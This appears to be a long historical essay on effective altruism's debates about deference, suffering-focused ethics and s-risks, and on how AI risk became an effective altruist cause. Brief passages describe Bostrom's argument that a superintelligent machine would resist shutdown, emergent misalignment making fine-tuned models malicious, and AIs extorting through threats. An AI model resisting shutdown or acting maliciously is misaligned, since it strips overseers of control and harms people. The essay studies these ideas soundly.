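In August 2013, after his trial at GiveWell and many conversations with Karnofsky, Beckstead proposed a rule to LessWrong's readers in *Common sense as a prior*. They should believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if those people had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He called this group's way of thinking "elite common sense". Its members had to be trustworthy by signs that most people would accept, such as success in business or science, because people who only seem impressive to you may share your blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-equivalent education.

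Beckstead gave more weight to what such people believe than to the reasons they offer. He described a Javanese folk remedy for night blindness, in which healers dripped juice from roasted lamb's liver into a child's eyes. Visiting researchers could not see how this would work until they noticed that the healers then fed the child the liver, which is rich in vitamin A. The healers were right to trust the treatment even though they did not understand it. Beckstead admitted that Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund where GiveWell's founders had worked, cared only about people's reasoning.

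Winning an argument is therefore weak evidence that you are right. An expert creationist could beat a schoolchild in a debate about evolution, but the child should still believe in evolution. Beckstead thought a better test of an unusual idea was whether you could convince a wide range of impressive people.

He applied this to his own friends. He suspected that outsiders would take LessWrong and effective altruism more seriously if they knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify great confidence in many of the communities' stranger views. He also criticised people who ignored the distant future because nobody could measure their effect on it. Most sensible people believe that better education or government will help later generations, so someone who acts as if such effects were zero is also departing from common sense.

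On this view, people who worried about AI needed to win over respected scientists. Beckstead acknowledged that the rule works badly when people will not consider the arguments carefully. Many AI researchers had not done so. He also allowed for betting on a few odd ideas when the possible gain was large, the possible loss was small, and the result would come fairly soon. Research on superintelligence fits those conditions less well than a start-up does.

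One commenter on *Common sense as a prior* was comfortable with elite opinion as "a point of departure rather than an eternal edict". To test the rule, Yudkowsky asked for a prediction that could soon be checked and on which elite common sense and LessWrong clearly disagreed. He conceded that he would have lost the last obvious test, because he had doubted that the Higgs boson existed before physicists found it.

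### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky set out his approach most fully in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, you break a decision into questions, make your best guess at each, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, you look at the decision from several angles, reach a conclusion from each, and limit the influence of very uncertain angles, however high the stakes they imply.

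Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people settle in space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then marks the estimates down. The vaccine charity loses half its value for optimistic evidence and half of what remains for doubts about its competence, which leaves a quarter. The space charity takes successive cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which leave one part in 8,000. Even then, the space charity wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which it could easily be if the calculation includes billions of future lives.

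A cluster thinker counts the space charity's high estimate as one point in its favour, but chooses the vaccine charity because it has a better organisation, experts support it and similar charities have a good record. A cluster thinker also gives a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

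Karnofsky distrusted long chains of reasoning because one bad step can ruin the conclusion. He mentioned Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a probability of between 50% and 80%. If all ten were 80%, the chance of success would be about 11%. But if one of them is really one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out a condition that unlikely, the chance is negligible. Karnofsky also imagined a drunk person who finds a clever argument for jumping from a height. That person should not try to fix the argument by discounting it, because being drunk would also impair their judgment of how much to discount.

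In the comments on the post, Robert Wiblin imagined donors choosing between a space charity and an ordinary one who then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than they thought. If they had already given space the highest mark for importance, the discovery would change nothing. He suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes, but make them in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky replied that ignoring the discovery might be quite rational, depending on how much else remained uncertain.

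Beckstead worried that several sound but trivial reasons, such as rudeness and company policy, could together outweigh one uncertain reason involving a nuclear meltdown. He also found a problem in the formula Karnofsky published with the post. Suppose one model values a bet at 1,000, give or take 10, and another at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives about 1,089, even though the second model implies that the value is almost certainly far higher.

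Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, pointed out that cluster thinking can look just like rationalisation, because someone who loses one argument moves on to the next. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook one for the other. He told people who wanted to change his mind to make their arguments less uncertain, for example by finding support from a quite different direction. He would not change his mind just because he could not find a flaw.

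Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas that common sense would reject too early. GiveWell itself had begun as a bet on such an idea. But he preferred to use sequence thinking for exploring ideas and rely on cluster thinking when making decisions. A large funder could also back several causes without settling which was best, so it could take AI seriously without giving up its work on malaria.

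Karnofsky acknowledged failures on both counts. GiveWell's earliest figures for the cost of saving a life had been too optimistic. He had also dismissed several important ideas as naive chains of logic, though their supporters had investigated them more thoroughly than he realised. One was the view of effective altruists concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophes were most worrying.

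### Deference after 2015

The debate over how far to trust one's own judgement returned in 2017. Gregory Lewis (2017) argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should almost always put the consensus of experts ahead of what they themselves find convincing. For example, an amateur who sees a compelling reason to buy a share should assume that professional traders have already seen it. Lewis thought effective altruists and rationalists in particular needed more of this modesty.

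Yudkowsky took the opposite side in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published at about the same time. Bayesian Investor's review, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), describes him as steering between too much respect for prestigious institutions and too much cynicism about them. He agreed that amateurs cannot beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. But nobody could get rich by correcting the Bank of Japan, so he did not think it absurd to trust economists who said its policy was wrong. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he warned that careless people find broken institutions wherever they look, such as someone who dismisses what physicists say about the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken.

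Both approaches leave open what to think about AI. Lewis's readers would have to decide who the experts are. Most AI researchers have not studied the risk closely, and many of those who have studied it did so because they were already worried. Yudkowsky's readers would have to judge whether AI researchers have good reasons to get the answer right, and people who already disagree with the researchers are likely to decide that the researchers don't.

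Two years later MacAskill posted a criticism of functional decision theory on LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had developed the theory and had by then written it up in an academic style. According to the theory, people should choose as if they were also deciding what any accurate predictor of their choice will predict. MacAskill imagined a choice between two boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which you can see and which will kill you painfully if you take that box. The right box is empty but costs $100. Long ago, someone who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases predicted your choice, and put a bomb in the left box only if they predicted you would take the right one. The theory implies that you should take the left box, because people disposed to do so almost never find a bomb there and save $100.

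MacAskill thought this was plainly wrong, since you know that the box will kill you, and he counted it against the theory. The theory's defenders kept the theory and gave up the intuition. They replied that a good decision procedure is one that does best across all the cases where it might be used, and that this case almost never happens.

Effective altruists still disagree about how far to trust such reasoning. *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) argues that most rankings of causes rest on philosophical evidence too weak to justify much confidence. Marcus Davis runs Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors on choosing between causes.

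## Why did those most concerned with suffering turn to AI?

Brian Tomasik's calculations about insects, which some effective altruists found silly, were based on the enormous number of insects and the moral view that preventing suffering comes first. The same two considerations, vast numbers and the priority of preventing suffering, led him to AI. A civilisation that spread through space, whether people or machines ran it, might contain far more minds than Earth ever has, and he feared that many of them would suffer.

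### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Classical utilitarians weigh the two equally and want to maximize happiness minus suffering. If humanity could either die out painlessly or settle the galaxy, where 10³⁵ people would live happily and 10²⁵ would live in agony, a classical utilitarian would choose the galaxy, since ten billion people would be happy for every one in agony. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would choose extinction.

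*The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), from the Foundational Research Institute (later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk), says that most suffering-focused views leave room for other values. It asks readers to imagine a visitor who could either make 1,000 miserable beings happy on one planet or create a million happy beings on another, empty planet. Many people would go to the miserable planet first. That might show only that existing beings have a stronger claim than possible ones, but people do not seem to discount the misery of possible beings in the same way. Creating a million miserable beings seems terrible even though none of them exists yet.

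In 2013 Toby Ord was surprised to find that some of his friends in effective altruism called themselves negative utilitarians. In the strictest version of that view, the right act is whichever leads to the least suffering, and happiness counts for nothing. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord repeated an old objection by the philosopher R. N. Smart that a strict negative utilitarian ought to support destroying the world, since the suffering this caused would be small compared with the suffering it prevented.

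Ord's main argument also applies to milder versions. People accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, for example when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everyone would gain by accepting 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. Someone who counts suffering three times as heavily as happiness would have to stop them. Ord also criticised the view that happiness can make up for any suffering except the extreme kind. A pinprick can be worsened into agony by steps too small to notice, so on this view one of those steps would have to make the suffering infinitely worse.

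Knutsson (2016) replied that Ord had made strong claims without caveats or references to published work that challenges them. The Center's essay partly answers the argument about trade-offs. Someone who walks barefoot over hot sand to reach the sea gets the swim as a reward, but if a computer created the painful and pleasant moments as separate minds, the minds in pain would get no reward. This case is closer to the choice about settling space, where some minds would suffer and others would be happy. It does not answer Ord's example, in which everyone gets their own reward.

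### From farm animals to space

Tomasik began as a classical utilitarian. In *Interview with Brian Tomasik*, he told Wiblin that a speech by the activist Ralph Nader in 2000 had made him care about social problems, and that Peter Singer's writing had persuaded him in 2005 that animals could suffer. He counted about 24 billion farm animals alive at any time and at least a trillion fish killed each year, but wild animals far outnumber both. Many species produce huge numbers of young, and nearly all of them die painfully within days.

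In June 2006 Tomasik wrote to David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through technology, and Pearce gave him a website for his essays. *History of This Website*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, describes how Tomasik changed his mind that year. He had thought creating new happy beings was a moral priority. Pearce's writing, and a friend who believed happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering, helped convince him that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of torture. In 2008 he replaced "Utilitarianism" in the site's title with "Reducing Suffering".

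By late 2012 he was working on Microsoft's search engine and giving to Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, which encourage people to eat fewer animals. He gave mainly to help wild animals. He hoped that people who came to sympathise with a pig would later sympathise with a minnow dying of parasites, and would stop assuming that more wilderness is always good. Those attitudes could matter a great deal if people ever took wildlife to other planets.

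### Tomasik's argument about the future

Tomasik first wrote *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in 2011, prompted by a question from Wiblin, and kept revising it until 2019, so some of its arguments may have been added later. It starts from the premise that human values may not control the future. Competition might favour minds with no interest in leisure or friendship, or an AI might pursue a goal that people would find pointless. Tomasik disagreed with people who expect a superintelligence to discover the moral truth and act on it. He doubted that there was such a truth, and pointed out that many brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway.

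His next premise was that people could multiply suffering even if they kept control. They might spread wildlife to other planets. Scientists might simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals felt pain. A large AI might contain what he called "suffering subroutines", smaller programs that learn from reward and punishment and resemble the pain systems in animal brains closely enough to suffer. If these programs were useful, their owners might run them in vast numbers. He also expected sources of suffering that nobody had yet imagined.

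Pearce, however, had proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik replied that nobody had found any such animals and that environmentalists might want to leave them alone. He thought total suffering would probably rise even if every planet had suffering animals and humanity rescued them all, because life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would rise even if only a small proportion of them suffered.

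The argument depends mostly on this premise about energy, which applies equally to happiness. Tomasik put the chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented at about 70%. He deliberately left happiness out of this estimate, so a classical utilitarian could accept it and still want to colonise space.

Tomasik also considered an AI that killed everyone and turned whatever it could reach into paperclips. He thought this might not end suffering, because an AI intelligent enough to do it would also need robots, engineers and scientific experiments, some of which might involve suffering minds. Such an AI might also settle space itself, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. For someone with Tomasik's values, this makes AI a different kind of problem from other threats to human survival.

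He also tested the argument against the possibility that aliens would colonise the region if humans did not. He assumed that colonisation guided by human values would be half as bad as colonisation by aliens, but that there was a 50% chance that human values would not stay in control and the result would be just as bad. The expected harm of human colonisation is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the harm the aliens would do. Human colonisation is therefore better only if the chance of aliens coming instead is above 75%, which he thought hard to believe. He admitted that other numbers could reverse the result.

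### The Swiss and German organisations

Tomasik's ideas gained an organised following in Switzerland. On 11 July 2013 he started a Facebook poll to name a new research institute on future suffering, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The Foundational Research Institute began that month, and Tomasik left Microsoft in October to focus on research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page records $28,422 in expenses for 2014 and none for 2013, because volunteers did all the work that year.

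The institute worked closely with GBS Switzerland, a Basel association that promoted effective altruism and had started as the local chapter of a German foundation. In 2013 the Swiss group also launched Sentience Politics, which campaigned for animals, partly through local referendums. The group was looking for donors too, but newspapers disliked the philosopher Adriano Mannino's idea of ranking charities. As Goldstein (2014) reports in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*, Mannino needed people who had money and understood ranking, and he found them among poker players.

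Over dinner in Switzerland, Mannino convinced Liv Boeree, a professional poker player who had won $1.6 million in a tournament. In 2014 they and a few others launched Raising for Effective Giving, whose members promised at least 2% of their winnings. Martin Jacobson wore its patch on his sleeve when he won that year's world championship. Its recommended charities included suppliers of bed nets and deworming pills, and it judged charities partly by the cost of saving a life. That suited GiveWell's readers as well as people who cared mainly about suffering. By its parent organisation's count, the project has raised over $14 million, including more than $6 million for global poverty, $3 million for animals and $3.5 million for preventing risks from new technologies.

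In November 2015 GBS Switzerland transferred its work to the new Effective Altruism Foundation, whose accounts show that its priorities moved towards the long-term future. Excluding grants to other charities, research accounted for about 10% of the Swiss groups' spending in 2014, and the Foundational Research Institute accounted for 18% in 2015. In 2016 the institute received 39% of the donations for the foundation's four main projects. Sentience Politics received 18%, although it had spent almost four times as much as the research programme in 2014.

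The institute was already working on AI. Kaj Sotala, a researcher there, received one of the AI safety grants that the Future of Life Institute announced in July 2015. A hiring notice from about that time, in the *Working At EA Organizations* series, advertised for somebody to study the likely course of AI "with the aim of reducing future suffering".

Others connected animals with the long-term future through "moral circle expansion", which means getting people to care about more kinds of beings. Anthis decided to work on this around 2014. He joined the foundation in 2016, helped to start the Sentience Institute, and later turned to the moral standing of artificial minds.

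### S-risks and extinction

In September 2016, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the institute's concern a short name, "s-risks", in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. S-risks, or suffering risks, were events that would bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", and they credited Tomasik with essentially coining the longer term. They thought the usual term, "existential risk", was unfortunate because it grouped extinction with futures full of suffering. As an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk, they gave a galaxy with 10²⁵ miserable inhabitants and 10³⁵ happy ones, in which humanity has largely fulfilled its potential.

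The standard case for preventing extinction is that the future could contain an immense number of good lives. Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, because it makes a future more likely without necessarily making it better. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much happiness a person thinks is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. If two donors both expect the future to contain 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, the one who requires ten should try to prevent extinction, but the one who requires a thousand should not.

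Althaus and Gloor expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering, plausibly a good deal more, if the two count equally. But they thought most of the expected happiness came from a few unlikely and extremely good futures. Some notable effective altruists had privately estimated the ratio of expected happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor considered this overconfident and suspected wishful thinking, since people would rather work towards a utopia than think about torture every day. They may have been right, but people who do think about torture every day could just as easily overestimate future suffering.

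One reply is that survival keeps options open, because people can stop colonising space if they later discover that it is bad, but they can't undo extinction. Tomasik answered that this relies on future people choosing well, and he expected most of them to use any new source of computing power to create more minds. Althaus and Gloor were more sympathetic, and thought people unsure of their moral views should welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

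Another reply is that if the people in charge care about both happiness and suffering, they will be able to create more happiness than the amount of suffering anyone could prevent. Althaus and Gloor agreed that this was a serious point, but argued that a future with vast happiness and little suffering requires getting nearly everything right. They argued that avoiding the worst outcomes might be easier, and that hardly anybody was trying to do so.

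People focused on preventing extinction and people focused on preventing suffering agree most about AI. An AI that nobody can control might kill everyone, and might also create suffering minds whenever they were even slightly useful to it, so some safety research reduces both dangers. But people who want to prevent extinction hope to build an AI that does what humanity wants, while Althaus and Gloor recommended "worst-case AI safety", which tries to rule out the most terrible failures first. They also worried that a ruthless AI might threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from a compassionate one. Human control of AI is not enough for them either, because the people in control might be cruel or careless. The two sides can also disagree outright about disaster shelters, which might save humanity but leave the survivors to rebuild a harsher society.

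### The case for cooperation

Tomasik advised against trying to stop humanity from reaching space, though his argument might seem to support doing so. He had resisted this advice when Carl Shulman first gave it to him, but eventually decided that Shulman was right. He argued that other people would keep developing the technology and would end up with most of the power. He thought suffering reducers had only a tiny chance of stopping them, but a much better chance of persuading them to avoid cruel simulations, for instance, in return for support.

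Suppose one donor gives $1,000 to promote space colonisation and another gives $1,000 to oppose it. If the two campaigns cancel out, both donors have wasted their money. They would do better to give the $2,000 to something they both want, such as research on controlling AI. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik extended the idea to nations and ideologies, and recommended democracy, tolerance and stronger global institutions to make such bargains possible. Ord was making a similar case from the other side in his work on moral trade, published in the journal *Ethics* in 2015.

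This is a practical answer to Smart's objection about destroying the world, but Tomasik's argument would have less force for someone who was confident of winning alone. He also thought confrontation would make people hate the idea of reducing suffering, which nearly everyone now supports. Althaus and Gloor added that other people's values often have their own legitimacy, a reason that does not depend on who is stronger.

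### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Foundational Research Institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020 and an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The Effective Altruism Foundation stopped operating in 2025. The Center still puts reducing suffering first, but much of its work is now ordinary research on language models.

The Center's researchers helped discover "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, often becomes malicious in general. According to the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, malicious personas are an especially worrying failure for people concerned with s-risks. An indifferent AI would cause suffering only as a by-product, while a malicious one might cause it deliberately. *Summer Update 2026* reported that the Center was narrowing this research to malevolent personas.

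The Center also studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AIs bargain that leave no party worse off. For example, two AIs that might carry out ruinous threats could agree beforehand to replace them with milder ones that have the same effect on the negotiations. In February 2026 the Center held a workshop on how AI companies could make such agreements more likely. The field remains small. The Center was trying to raise $400,000 for 2026, and 80,000 Hours lists s-risks among its "emerging challenges", below top areas such as power-seeking AI, factory farming and the suffering of wild animals.

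## How did AI risk become one of effective altruism's causes?

Like Tomasik, most effective altruists who took up AI risk were thinking of enormous numbers of future lives, but they expected those lives to be good and feared that extinction would prevent them. Their argument goes back to a short 2003 philosophy paper that does not single out AI.

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many possible lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the galaxies around us. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our own galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for each second of delay. If computers can run human minds, the loss is about 10²⁹ possible lives per second.

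Bostrom argued that these numbers are a much stronger reason to be careful than to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and we are unlikely to bring settlement forward by more than a few decades. If humanity dies out first, it loses the whole period. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase today usually mean the loss from extinction, although Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay.

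The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks we have duties only to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction is bad mainly because it would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom put this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. He added that even people who hold this view should allow a 1% chance that some of us will live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies. But they would want new technology to come soon as well as safely, because otherwise they might die of old age first.

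Rationalists knew Bostrom's paper early. In it, he thanked Robin Hanson for comments, three years before Hanson started Overcoming Bias. Peter (2007), in the post *Astronomical Waste* on the blog Bayesian Investor, already took the paper to mean that philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing extinction.

### "Optimal philanthropy"

The Singularity Institute applied this reasoning to AI in its appeals to donors. Anna Salamon ended the 2009 Singularity Summit with a talk she called "a back-of-the-envelope calculation". The New Atlantis reported her complaint that people spend four years at medical school because they like the idea of being a doctor, without even comparing salaries. She made a similar calculation for her employer, telling potential donors that a dollar to the institute saved, very crudely, eight of the people now alive. Peter Wildeford replied that if this was true, he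 would be giving the institute his money.

In December 2010, the month of LessWrong's contest on efficient charity, the Singularity Institute launched the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, an appeal named after Jaan Tallinn and another donor. The institute asked readers whether they were interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defined as "maximizing the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent". This definition required donors to accept an estimate of future benefit, whereas GiveWell's readers looked for measured results.

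The following July, the Singularity Institute appealed for money again in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*. It planned, among other things, to publish well-researched documents arguing that reducing existential risk was optimal philanthropy. The institute had already been raising money on that argument, but apparently did not think anyone had yet made it properly.

### Beckstead's thesis

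In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead (2013) argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He also argued that some of the things we could do would change how that future goes by more than a ridiculously small amount. He concluded that what matters most is doing what is best for the course our descendants will take.

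He illustrated this with numbers. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Its expected future is then at least ten billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. If those centuries are as good as ours, the reduction is 100 times as good as making the present century go twice as well.

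The calculation assumes that a good century in the distant future is worth as much as a good century now. Many economists would discount the future one. Beckstead answered with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child later steps on it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an injury 110 years from now is less than a hundredth as bad as the same injury ten years from now, which is hard to believe. The calculation also assumes risk neutrality, which means treating a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit as worth exactly a millionth of that benefit. Beckstead admitted that this leads to a paradox when the chances are tiny and the benefits enormous, and that he had no solution.

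None of this was specific to AI. Beckstead's examples of what people had done about extinction were tracking asteroids, building bunkers, watching for epidemics and reducing nuclear arsenals. He also disagreed with Bostrom that preventing existential catastrophe had to be the main goal, since a small but permanent improvement in people's values might be easier to achieve. He didn't rule out ordinary charity either, because helping people makes them more productive, which speeds up development. He estimated that passing through this century a year faster might reduce the danger of nuclear war enough to add 100 expected years, though he was open to someone else calculating that it would do the opposite.

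Beckstead's acknowledgements show how closely the groups were reading one another by then. He thanked Toby Ord, Jonah Sinick, Katja Grace, Holly Morgan and Geoff Anders for comments, and Carl Shulman for extensive written comments. Bostrom gave early feedback, and MacAskill read every chapter. A summary of the first chapter then appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Blog, according to a comment on *Nick Beckstead on the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

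Some readers accepted the argument but not the projects. In *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*, which he wrote while living in Oxford in the summer of 2013, Wildeford cited Bostrom and Beckstead and agreed that the far future was "by far" the most important thing to consider. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, also cites Bostrom's and Beckstead's works, as its precedents.

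### AI safety beside a malaria charity

To compare AI safety with bed nets, a donor needs to know how many lives are at stake, how much the work reduces the risk, and what it costs. In a later profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin put the risk of a serious AI catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Spending on the problem was about $10 million a year, and he guessed that doubling the effort would cut the risk by about a hundredth.

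If the risk is 1%, the lowest estimate, and the catastrophe would be extinction, doubling the effort for a century costs $1 billion and lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. About seven billion people are alive now. Beckstead's figure of ten billion years gives 10¹⁸ future lives, assuming ten billion in each century. For the malaria charity, GiveWell's estimate is $3,300 for each life saved, as reprinted by Carey (2015) in *The Effective Altruism Handbook*.

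| Use of $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 300,000 | $3,300 |
| AI safety, counting only people alive now | 700,000 | $1,400 |
| AI safety, counting future people equally | 100 trillion | a thousandth of a cent |

The case for AI safety over bed nets depends on the premise that possible future people count as much as living ones. If they do, AI safety would still beat bed nets even if Wiblin's guess about the effect of the work were 100 million times too optimistic, but if they don't, the two are close enough that a modest error could reverse the result. Beckstead had said much the same in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of his thesis, where he wrote that priorities such as health in the developing world would become more pressing if his assumptions were significantly relaxed.

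The errors in these estimates are probably large. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong post, also counted only living people. It assumed that AI carried a 10% risk, that 100 good papers costing $100,000 each would persuade another 30% of researchers to take safety seriously, and that this would remove 30% of the risk. On those assumptions, each dollar reduces the risk by three in a billion. The post gave the result as a little over two lives per dollar, which its writer found suspiciously large, but its own figures give 21. That is about 30,000 times the number in the table, although both calculations use the same method and the same seven billion people.

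When future people are counted, errors of this size don't matter unless the work does harm. If AI safety research made a catastrophe slightly more likely, as Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute's might, counting future people would also make the expected harm astronomically large.

### How organisations adopted the cause

In July 2013, just after the first Effective Altruism Summit, Muehlhauser published "Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism" on LessWrong. He listed poverty reduction, "meta" work such as recruiting effective altruists, the far future, and animal suffering, in rough order of size. He put MIRI, which he ran, under the far future rather than making AI a separate area, and cited Bostrom's paper and Beckstead's thesis as the reasons for caring about the far future.

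Muehlhauser said he had left out environmentalism because he did not know of many effective altruists who had looked closely at the four areas and still thought the environment most important, whereas the groups he named had mostly influenced one another. His list therefore described who belonged to the movement, and many of those people had just spent a week together. Arguments had persuaded some of them to care about the far future, but AI was on the list because MIRI's staff were already part of the community.

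Contact was even closer in Oxford. By July 2013, Beckstead belonged to both the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*), as did Ord. In November, an anonymous philanthropist asked Beckstead and Shulman what they would do with unlimited money. They answered in *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* (Beckstead and Shulman, 2013) that they would systematically examine a wide variety of causes. One reader asked why they thought AI was close enough to include with the other existential risks they listed. Shulman mentioned in the same discussion that he had just arranged another meeting with GiveWell Labs.

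In about early 2014, 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* gave eleven causes scores out of five for importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness". Priorities research and promoting effective altruism tied for first with 14 points each. Global catastrophic risks came third with 11, including only two for tractability, because nobody was sure what would reduce the risks. Factory farming and global health followed with 10 each. AI appeared only under global catastrophic risks, beside synthetic biology, as part of "an unusual view we take seriously".

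The authors also sketched eight alternative lists for readers who disagreed with them, including people who were averse to risk or put more trust in common sense. Global catastrophic risks remained near the top in only two. The ranking therefore depended on particular judgements about the future and about evidence. The authors had discussed causes "heavily" with the Centre's strategy team, which was in touch with the Oxford researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. In an organisation this small, a few conversations could have a large influence. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours recalled on its podcast that eight or ten people had worked in a tiny room behind an estate agent's.

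### The Giving What We Can pledge

Giving What We Can's members had promised to give 10% of their income to fight poverty in developing countries. In *GWWC Pledge History*, Jeff Kaufman uses archived copies of the organisation's website to date changes to this pledge. Between February and June 2014, the organisation changed the pledge's aim from fighting poverty to helping "people in developing countries, now and in the years to come". Kaufman found no public discussion of this change, although it allowed members to give to work on existential risk if they thought the benefit to people in developing countries justified the donation. Between 27 November 2014 and 7 January 2015, the organisation broadened the aim again, to "improve the lives of others", wherever they lived.

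The second change followed a long argument. In *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge?*, staff explained that they wanted one clear action to offer new readers of the books on effective altruism that Singer and MacAskill were about to publish. They argued that having a different pledge for each cause would divide the movement. The organisation would continue to evaluate only poverty charities.

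A commenter, Gregory, was strongly opposed. He pointed out that practically every morally serious person approves of helping the very poor, while animal welfare and existential risk have much less common-sense support. Giving What We Can attracted people who were not fully convinced effective altruists, and he thought they helped keep the movement from becoming insular and arrogant. He feared that its work on poverty would become a facade, kept up by insiders who thought something else mattered more. He preferred a separate pledge for people neutral between causes. The reply was that a member who gave to the Future of Humanity Institute could still care deeply about malaria.

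People who worried about AI gained little from the pledge's new wording. The staff noted that the existing pledge already covered future people and that some members already believed in averting future catastrophes. The new wording mattered more to people who wanted to give to animal charities. The main reasons for the change were the expected publicity and the wish to keep the community together, rather than any new argument about AI.

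### "Superintelligence" and Puerto Rico

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made a detailed case for worrying about AI in particular, which "Astronomical Waste" had not. He argued that almost any goal would give a very intelligent machine reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. The EA Forum credits the book with getting many effective altruists interested in AI safety, and Beckstead's thesis with getting many interested in the long-term future, but gives no figures for either. Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for years, but Bostrom was an Oxford professor writing a book for general readers and other academics.

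In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers from universities and companies at a conference in Puerto Rico. Many leading researchers signed the institute's open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter mentioned possible pitfalls but not extinction, so people could sign it without accepting any of Bostrom's claims about humanity colonizing other galaxies.

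This mostly happened outside effective altruism. Effective altruists had heard for years that experts did not share their concern, and now some experts publicly did, which helped change Karnofsky's mind. But the rationalists had already won over two of the Future of Life Institute's founders. Tallinn had been funding the Singularity Institute since at least 2010, and Tegmark had joined its advisory board by July 2011. The two helped bring in the scientists whose opinion then impressed others.

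### The handbook of 2015

The Centre for Effective Altruism published its handbook on 23 April 2015, according to Timelines Wiki. In the introduction, Singer and MacAskill give extreme poverty, ill health, climate change, gender inequality, animal suffering and the risk of war as examples of the world's problems, but do not mention AI.

The case for preventing extinction has its own chapter, which Beckstead and Singer wrote with Matt Wage. They ask readers to imagine that the eruption of the Toba volcano about 70,000 years ago had killed all our ancestors. They argue that those deaths would have been terrible, but trivial beside the loss of the 100 billion people who have lived since. They then make the same argument about extinction today, listing asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" as possible causes, again without naming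 AI. They also leave open the possibility that the best protection is simply to improve the lives of people alive now.

In the book, readers could learn about AI only from Muehlhauser's list of focus areas and MIRI's chapter, one of seven in which organisations introduced themselves. Singer's name on the extinction chapter shows how widely the case for preventing extinction had spread, since most donors knew him for his drowning child thought experiment. MIRI was probably included more because it belonged to the movement than because of that case, since the extinction chapter gives no reason to prioritise AI over asteroids.

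### Cause neutrality

A movement committed to cause neutrality cannot easily rule out a cause in advance. In 2014, a rule that effective altruists support only work with measured results would have kept out AI, but it would also have excluded much of the research on priorities that 80,000 Hours ranked first, since by its own account progress there is hard to see. A rule that causes must appeal to common sense, as Gregory wanted for the pledge, would have excluded most work on farm animals.

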